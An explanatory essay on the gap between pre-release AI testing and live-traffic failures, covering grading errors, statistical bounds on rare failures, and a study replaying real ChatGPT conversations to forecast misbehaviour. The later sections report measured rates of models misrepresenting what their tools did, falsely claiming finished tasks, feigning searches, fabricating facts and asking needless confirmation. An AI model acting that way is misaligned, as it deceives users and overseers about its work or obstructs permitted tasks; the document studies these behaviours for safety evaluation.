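# Why pre-deployment tests miss failures on live traffic, and how production logs are used to justify more autonomy for AI systems

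## Basic ideas about test sets, live traffic and human review

Developers usually test an AI system before release by running it on a fixed set of cases and counting its errors. After release, the system meets inputs that its developers did not choose, and it often makes errors that the tests did not reveal. Many organisations therefore begin by having staff approve or check what the system does and record its mistakes. If the record looks good for long enough, they let the system act with less checking. Deployers have used such records to argue for less checking of software that writes code, software that renews medical prescriptions, and driverless cars. This practice depends on how well test results predict performance after release, and how well performance under supervision predicts performance without it.

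Suppose an online shop wants an AI assistant to handle refund requests by chat. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text) with access to software tools. It can look up an order, read the shop's refund policy and send money. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the assistant finds the order, confirms that the policy covers breakage and sends the refund. Its autonomy is the extent to which it does this without a human approving or checking each step.

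*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the typical failures of customer-service agents: wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misread intentions. The shop's agent may grant a refund that the policy forbids or refuse one that it allows, and these two errors leave very different traces.

### The evaluation set

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test cases on which the developer scores a system before release. One case for the refund assistant might consist of a fictional customer, an order history, a complaint, and the result the assistant should reach. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates the transcript of a test (everything the agent wrote and did) from its outcome (the state of the world afterwards). These can differ in a refund case, because an assistant can tell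 a customer that the money is on its way when the shop's database contains no payment. The component that scores a test is called a grader. Anthropic's example of a refund test combines several graders. A program confirms that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity first, and a second language model judges whether the agent explained the decision clearly.

The best-known public set of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Its retail half has 115 tasks in a fictional store with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer is in debt, sad and brief, and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. When the conversation ends, a program compares the store's database with the single correct final state and checks that the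 agent gave the customer any figures the task required. The researchers simplified the rules of real shops and reworded each customer's instructions over repeated trials until no ambiguity remained, so that only one final state would be correct. This makes scoring fast and objective, but it removes the ambiguity that is common in real customers' requests.

The people who build a test set choose its cases, rarely at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 published test sets for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. In 43.3% of them, researchers had written at least some cases by hand, 42.6% reused cases from older sets, and 31.2% included cases generated by a language model (many sets mix sources). Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. A company building a private set has more freedom. Anthropic advises teams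 to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from failures they have seen. This is sensible for finding bugs, but past failures, like invented cases, are not a random sample of customer use.

Suppose the refund assistant fails 4 of the 100 cases in a test set. Its error rate on that set is 4%, but its error rate on other cases may be different. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance on evaluation statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider margin of error, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Probability theory can determine how wide the margin should be for a test with few or no failures. The shop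 also wants a third number, the error rate on its own customers' requests, which may not resemble those questions at all.

A single run also hides inconsistency. A language model's output is partly random, so the same assistant can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on an average attempt, but its chance of solving a task in all of eight attempts was below 25%. Current models do far better, but an agent that succeeds at a task three times in four will still succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

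### Live traffic and edge cases

Live traffic is the stream of inputs that a deployed system receives from real users and its real surroundings. For the shop, it begins when the chat window opens to customers. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) says that many customer service requests are easy enough for a simple standard procedure, but a meaningful share are hard because the customer has several goals that depend on one another or attaches a fallback ("if the blue one is out of stock, then refund me"). A difference between the mix of requests in the evaluation set and the mix in live traffic is a distribution shift. If hard requests make up a tenth of the evaluation set and a third of the traffic, the assistant's overall error rate will rise after release even though it handles each kind of request as well as before.

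Edge cases are unusual inputs or situations that the designers did not foresee or rarely test. For example, a courier delivers one parcel twice and the customer wants to return "the other one", or a woman asks for a refund to her late husband's closed bank account. Each edge case may be very rare, but there can be many of them. If 200 different edge cases each turn up once in 10,000 requests, together they make up 2% of traffic, and a set of 100 cases drawn at random from that traffic would contain about two of the 200.

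An agent's test score depends on how the simulated customer talks as well as what it asks for. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with people (451 in total), keeping the agent and the tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose language models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most accommodating one. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite, gave their details up front, and rarely pushed back when the agent made mistakes. One of them, GPT-4o, wrote a short message in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for the people. The comparison probably understates the gap between simulated and real customers, because the participants were crowd workers acting out a script with none of their own money at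 stake.

### The production log and its error labels

Once the assistant is deployed, the shop keeps a production log, which records the system's inputs, outputs and actions, along with any errors somebody noticed. An entry might hold the customer's messages, the order data the assistant retrieved, the version of the policy in force at the time, and the payment. Even this much can be hard to assemble. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists fragmented logging across separate computer systems among the obstacles practitioners face.

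The last part of the definition is harder to meet. A log entry may show that the assistant paid a customer $40 for a kettle, but not whether it should have. An evaluation set includes the right answer, or label, for each case, whereas somebody has to add labels to a log afterwards. Rao and colleagues cite research in which such labels are often late, expensive or unobtainable. The shop can get them from users, its own staff or an automated grader.

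Users are the cheapest source of human review, but they provide the least of it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public tool that reviews research papers voted on 690 of 27,587 comments, or 2.5%. The users who respond are also unrepresentative. A participant in the NIST workshops expected that people would mostly ignore pop-up surveys, or that only the unhappy would answer them. With refunds, we can expect customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses to complain and those whom it wrongly pays to keep quiet. Complaints also measure satisfaction rather than correctness, and as Nam and colleagues point out, a user can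 be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

Staff who review cases can apply the policy itself, which makes their labels better, but they cost money and also make mistakes. Teams often check an automated grader against human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if a team treats those labels as the truth, it measures the grader's agreement with the reviewer, even where the reviewer is wrong.

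Automated graders can cover every entry in the log. Some apply fixed rules and others are language models with written instructions, but both kinds can be very inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues' human participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement may be due to mistakes by the participants, since a customer can be content with a refund that the policy forbids. In a case Anthropic describes, faulty grading was clearly responsible for part of a low score. One of its models scored 42% on a test of reproducing scientific results, then 95% after researchers fixed the grading and some unclear tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software setup. One grading rule had marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991.

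### False negatives and false positives

Any check on the assistant's decisions, human or automatic, can pass a bad decision or flag a good one. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 refund decisions, of which 50 were bad.

| | Check blocks it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decision | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Acceptable decision | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

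The false negative rate is the share of bad cases that a check lets through, here 15 of 50, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly blocks, here 95 of 950, or 10%. ("Positive" means that the check raised an alarm, so a false negative is a missed alarm.) Each rate has its own denominator. Although the check blocked only 10% of acceptable decisions, most of the decisions it blocked, 95 of 130, were acceptable, because there were many more acceptable decisions than bad ones.

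*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these two error rates to illustrate how a faulty grader distorts a score. The check passes 870 decisions, so a shop that relied on it would report 87% of decisions as acceptable when the true figure is 95%. If only half the assistant's decisions were acceptable, the same check would pass 60% of all its decisions. With these rates, the check overstates the true figure when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%. A team that knows both rates can correct the score by subtracting the false negative rate from the pass rate and dividing by one minus the sum of the two rates. Here that gives (0.87 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.95. To know the rates, the team needs cases that humans have also labelled. In one of the paper's settings with this same grader, it took about 200 such cases to narrow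 the corrected score to a range of ten percentage points.

Most shops would use a simpler method. A member of staff would review the 130 blocked decisions, confirm that 35 were bad, and log 35 errors. The recorded error rate would then be 3.5%, but the true rate would be 5%, because the 15 bad decisions that were not blocked would be logged as successes.

### Degrees of human review

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, defined by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch and press an off switch. A coarser scale with four degrees of review is enough for the refund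 assistant.

Under full approval, the assistant proposes each refund and a member of staff accepts or rejects it before any money moves. Under sampling, the assistant pays refunds on its own and staff check some of its decisions afterwards. If they choose the cases at random, regardless of whether anything looked wrong, the check is a random audit. Under escalation, the assistant hands certain cases to a human and decides the others itself. The trigger may be a rule, such as any refund above $100, or the assistant's own uncertainty. With no review, the assistant decides everything, and people at most read the log and keep the power to shut the assistant down. Shops can mix these arrangements, and an obvious combination is escalation with random audits.

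The amount of human review a system is supposed to get can differ from the amount it actually gets. For example, a clerk who approves 400 refunds an hour is probably not reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the problem of users who stop paying attention and give meaningless approvals, and Rao and colleagues report the related worry that human reviewers cannot keep up with a system's speed.

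The amount of human review also determines which decisions get labeled in the log. If a person must approve every decision, each one gets a label, though the label may be poor. When people review only escalated cases, the labels are concentrated on those that the assistant or a rule flagged as doubtful, and the assistant's confident mistakes go unlabeled unless a customer complains. A shop that reduces review therefore loses some of the evidence it would need to tell whether the reduction was a mistake.

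### From evidence to less review

Deployers draw two inferences from this evidence. One is that a good test score means a release is safe. For example, they may conclude that an assistant is ready to face customers because it got 96 of 100 test cases right. This inference fails if 100 cases were too few, if customers make a different mix of requests or are less cooperative than the simulated ones, or if the grader was wrong about what counts as right.

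The other argument uses a good production record to justify less review. Clerks review every refund for six months and overturn one in 500, so the shop stops requiring their approval. More careful deployers reduce review in stages and set in advance the condition, or gate, that the record must meet before each step. The record comes from real customers, which removes the main weakness of the test score. But the one in 500 counts only errors that the clerks noticed. The losses over those six months also came from the assistant and the clerks working together, so they are a poor guide to what the assistant would lose alone. And some customers will behave differently once they learn that nobody is checking.

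## What probability theory says a clean test can show

A system's error rate on live traffic depends on how often each kind of input arrives and how often the system gets that kind wrong. If f₁ is the share of traffic that belongs to kind 1, e₁ is the error rate on that kind, and so on through k kinds, the overall error rate is

E = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + fₖeₖ

Suppose the shop's refund assistant gets 1% of routine requests wrong and 20% of unusual ones. If 5% of requests are unusual, its error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. If 20% are unusual, its error rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.8%. The same model makes errors about two and a half times as often in the second case.

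A shop that knows its live mix can use this formula to correct a test score by measuring the error rate on each kind of request and weighting it by that kind's share of live traffic. The correction works only if the error rate within each kind stays the same when the traffic changes, and unusual requests may well be harder in the week after Christmas than in June. It also needs enough test cases of each kind. If a 100-case set contains five unusual requests, an assistant that fails 20% of such requests will still pass all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The shop can't apply the correction to a kind of request that nobody thought to include in the test, because it has no measured error rate for that kind.

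Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another. Developers can address this by drawing test cases from live traffic, as they do when they replay real conversations with a new model. But even a perfectly representative test can support only a limited claim, and the limit depends on the number of test cases.

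### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant makes no errors in a test of n cases. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, its chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can look for the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

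A clean run of 100 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%. To claim fewer than 1 error in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 clean cases. If one error turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 47,000 cases. A system that meets the claim can still fail the test. An assistant that errs once in 20,000 requests has half the claimed error rate, but it would get through 30,000 cases without an error only about 22% of the time.

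The derivation raises (1 − p) to the power n, which is valid only if the result on one case gives no information about the result on another. Teams often break this condition when they produce test cases in bulk. Suppose a team writes 3,000 complaints and uses a language model to paraphrase them, giving ten versions of each. If the assistant treats all ten versions alike, the 30,000 cases provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones, and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

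Each case must also be drawn at random from the traffic the claim is about. A clean run on 30,000 routine requests supports a claim about routine requests only. Fewer than a fifth of the published test sets Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling, so the rule does not strictly apply to most of them.

Finally, the rule assumes that somebody notices every error. The refund check described earlier missed 30% of bad decisions. With a check like that, the bound after a clean test is 3/(0.7n), or about 4.3/n. The same correction applies to production logs, where a much larger share of errors often goes unnoticed.

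### The long tail

When a test does find errors, fixing them may not make the system much safer. The improvement depends on how many different causes the errors have.

Suppose 10,000 inputs, or triggers, make the assistant fail, and each turns up once in a million requests. Together they cause failures in 1% of requests. In a test of 1,000 random requests, the team will find about ten of the triggers. If it fixes ten, 9,990 remain, and the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.999%.

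The test measured the failure rate accurately, but the repairs hardly changed it. If the team now runs the same 1,000 cases again, the assistant will pass them all. A careless use of the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. The rule does not apply here because the team made its repairs to fit those very cases. Even with fresh cases and perfect repairs, the team would have to run about 690,000 requests to find half the triggers, and about 4.6 million to bring the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000. (The example assumes that each repair removes one trigger. A change to a language model's training or instructions may remove hundreds of related triggers at once, or create new ones.)

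The best-known data on rare faults come from a 1984 paper by Ed Adams, who examined several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products and traced each failure to its origin. In *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduced his results, grouping faults by the average time a user would run the software before a given fault caused a failure. The distribution was nearly the same for all nine products, and the table gives the averages.

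| Years of use per failure | Share of all faults | Share of the failures users met |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults were so rare that one user would wait 5,000 years to encounter a particular one. The rarest faults, in the top four rows, made up 91% of the total but caused only about 15% of failures, while the most frequent 1.4%, in the bottom two rows, caused more than half. This differs from the invented example, in which rare triggers caused every failure. In software like IBM's, the first repairs prevent many failures, and the difficulty comes later, when only the rare faults remain.

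Littlewood and Strigini show the same slowdown in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. The estimate had grown less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Repairs can also cause new failures. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from an earlier attempt to fix something else. Littlewood and Strigini cite the same work as evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

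Cobb and Mills concluded that testers should pick test cases at random, in proportion to expected use, instead of trying to exercise every path through a program. They calculated from Adams's data that a fix found by testing typical use lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as much as a fix found by trying to cover every path. I think they are right about ordinary bugs, but their calculation counts all failures equally. If a fault that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of use can kill somebody, testing typical use is not enough, because it mostly finds frequent nuisances.

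### Very high reliability

Some systems need to be more reliable than any practical test could confirm. Civil airliners, for example, are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

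In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for a failure.

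Developers can't avoid the wait by extrapolating from the improvement they see as they remove bugs, because each bug is rarer than the last and takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

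Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief (the prior) and revises it as evidence comes in. If an observer with no prior knowledge of a program sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of a thousand more. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must first see a billion, or start with strong reasons to trust the program. In one of their examples, someone who wants even odds of a million clean hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in those odds before the test starts.

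Despite these results, testing an AI assistant for modest reliability may still be feasible. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is a much looser requirement than one in a billion, and a chat assistant is much easier to test than a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could check even the one-in-a-billion requirement in about 16 months. They thought few life-critical systems were like this. Many AI agents are closer to it, since a developer can run thousands of simulated conversations at once.

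In a follow-up paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that confidence now depended more on whether the simulation and the component that judges its outputs could be trusted. In their view, how low a failure rate can be demonstrated depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They said their earlier paper had not set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses for all software, although it was commonly read that way.

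Driverless cars are hard to test for fatal crashes because deaths are rare per mile and real miles take time to drive. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, examined how far such cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At the time of the report, the developer with the most experience had logged about 1.3 million miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet could support the same claim about injuries with about 3.9 million injury-free miles.

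Some of the claims Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles to test, and existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Much of the evidence would have to come from cars already in service, as robotaxi crash rates now do.

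### Adding evidence from before the test

The RAND calculation leaves out everything known about the cars before they reach the road, including what their makers learned from analysing the design, testing components and running simulations. Strigini and several colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method for including such evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to driverless cars, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it.

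An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers hold beliefs that detailed, and if they pick a convenient formula instead, it may be more optimistic than they realise. The conservative method needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000." It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those consistent with that statement.

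A simple case shows the effect. Suppose the engineer wants to claim a failure rate of at most p, and before testing has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some stricter value ε. The least favourable prior puts all the confidence at exactly ε and all the doubt just above p, because a system that only slightly misses the target is the bad system most likely to pass a test. After n clean cases, the engineer's confidence in the claim is at least

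θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Let p be 1 in 10,000 and ε be 1 in 100,000. An engineer who starts out 90% confident needs about 8,300 clean cases to become 95% confident of the claim, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. One who starts out 50% confident needs about 32,700, and one who starts out 10% confident needs about 57,000. (The comparison is a loose one, because 95% here is a degree of belief, whereas in the rule of three it describes how often a test would mislead.)

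The saving in testing comes entirely from the prior, so the 90% has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues say that the large gains depend on a design that gives strong grounds to expect safety before road testing, though they also found that limited prior knowledge could support some useful claims. Strong grounds are hard to find. A company might point to its record with earlier products, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded n times out of n should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine successes out of nine would give 10/11, or about 91%, and that assumes the new product is like the old ones. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a small, simple program, but I doubt that anyone could now defend 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for a large language model without a great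 deal of testing.

In the simple form above, the method also needs independent cases, live traffic that resembles the test, and a system that stays the same. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, a 2022 paper, argues that conservative Bayesian assessment can work without assuming independence. Keeping the system the same is especially difficult for AI, since developers often change models and instructions. Littlewood and Strigini argued that people have to run a repaired program for a long time to be sure the repair has not introduced a new fault. A team that switches to a new model cannot simply count the old model's clean cases as evidence for the new one.

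### Forecasting failures that a test did not produce

The calculations so far treat each test case as a pass or a fail, but a language model may pass a case on the first attempt and fail it on the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this variation to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model's answer would show some unwanted behaviour, which they called the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that look safe after one attempt may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion.

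Rare failures become likely over enough queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce one, so researchers have tried to predict how high that likelihood would get in a much larger sample than the one they tested.

The researchers first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts that under fairly general conditions the high end of a distribution will approach one of three standard forms. The researchers assume that their scores approach the Gumbel form. In that form, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a roughly straight line at the high end.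 They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to the score that only 1 query in 100,000 would exceed, then convert that score back into a probability.

To check the forecasts, the team had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment. For the worst query, the forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. This difference is important because a forecast that is too low falsely reassures developers.

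Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that signaled a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tested ordinary use by giving a model various instructions from fictional companies and asking it multiple-choice questions about topics such as avoiding being shut down. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 0.05 overall. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

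I find these results encouraging, but they do not remove the need for large tests. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a popular model answers billions of queries. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test. Finally, the method needs raised probabilities of failure from which to extrapolate, and a small test may contain none if a failure has a single rare trigger and similar inputs never cause it.

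Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and live queries came from the same source, so their forecasts account for growth in the number of queries but not for changes in the mix. They suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, but note that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. They also propose running the method on live traffic, where a developer could notice a rise in the highest elicitation probability before the first failure.

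## Experiments that replay real conversations before release

A developer with a model already in use can test a new model by taking real conversations, deleting the old model's replies and having the new model answer instead. In June 2026, OpenAI published a study of this method, which it called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

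The usual safety tests do not predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because developers write or choose the prompts to be hard. A model that fails on 10% of these prompts might fail on one ordinary request in 1,000 or one in a million, and nobody can work out which from the score alone.

### The procedure

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
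2. The candidate, meaning the model that the developer may release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the graders, which here are language models.
5. The graders label the replies. The share they flag for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
6. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the developer compares the two rates.

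A random sample of real conversations contains each kind of request in roughly its real proportion, including kinds nobody has thought of, so a developer who replays the sample does not have to list the kinds and weight them by their share of traffic. Freezing the graders stops the developer from adjusting them once the real results are in.

The replay is still an approximation, because the candidate model writes only one reply and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. In a real deployment, the candidate model would have written those too, and the user might have responded differently. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

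### Data and rival forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so the results describe ordinary consumer chat.

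The GPT-5.4 forecasts covered the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful or forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers compared replay with two other ways of forecasting. The first was OpenAI's existing safety test, which uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and covers nine of the content categories. The second assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

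They also registered three hypotheses in advance: replay would predict better than the previous model's rates, it would predict better than the hard prompts, and no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

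### Replay against hard prompts

The main result from Williams and colleagues is that replay was better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common with a new model. In 13 cases where the hard prompts offered a comparison and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times.

Replay does have an advantage, but it is smaller than these figures suggest, because a developer can't know before release which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 comparable cases, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts were right 16 times. Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. Replay got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right.

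Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned support for extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change at each release. In real use, the rate of unsafe replies in this category rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Replay correctly forecast a rise, but only to 1.3.

Replay also estimated GPT-5.4's actual rates more accurately in six of the nine content categories. The p-value was 0.047, meaning that a lead this large would arise about 5% of the time if neither method were better. But the researchers found a mistake in their hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Correcting it reduced the number of categories where replay was more accurate from eight to six, and they do not count the result as confirmation of their hypothesis. With the forecasts made before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

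### Replay against assuming no change

Replay scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The less likely a forecast made the real counts, the more the score penalises it, so large misses on common behaviours matter most. The table shows three of replay's better forecasts and three of its worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

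| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

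In the first row, GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done three times as often as GPT-5.2, and replay predicted this increase almost exactly. The worst failure is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

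The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the behaviours range from about 2 to more than 300 cases per 100,000, and any method that can separate common behaviours from rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming no change. The median error is a factor of roughly 1.5 for both.

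Replay was more useful when behaviour changed. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a constant bias in their replay, which matters most when the true rate barely changes. A developer can reduce this bias by replaying the same conversations with both the old and new models and comparing the results. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its July 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) forecast that the model would misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

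### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed after the old model's traffic was recorded, or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions inside ChatGPT. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 had its own traffic, then replayed that traffic with the same model. The model and the conversations then matched the real deployment, so any remaining difference came from the replay environment.

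Let A be GPT-5.4's real rate for some behaviour, B its rate when it replays its own conversations, and C its rate when it replays GPT-5.2's. Then

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

C/A is the total error of the forecast, B/A is the error from the environment, and C/B is the error from using older conversations. The last two errors can cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

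The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched production exactly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they didn't use the same software that generates ChatGPT's real replies, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, because a replay may not reproduce what a browsing tool would have returned.

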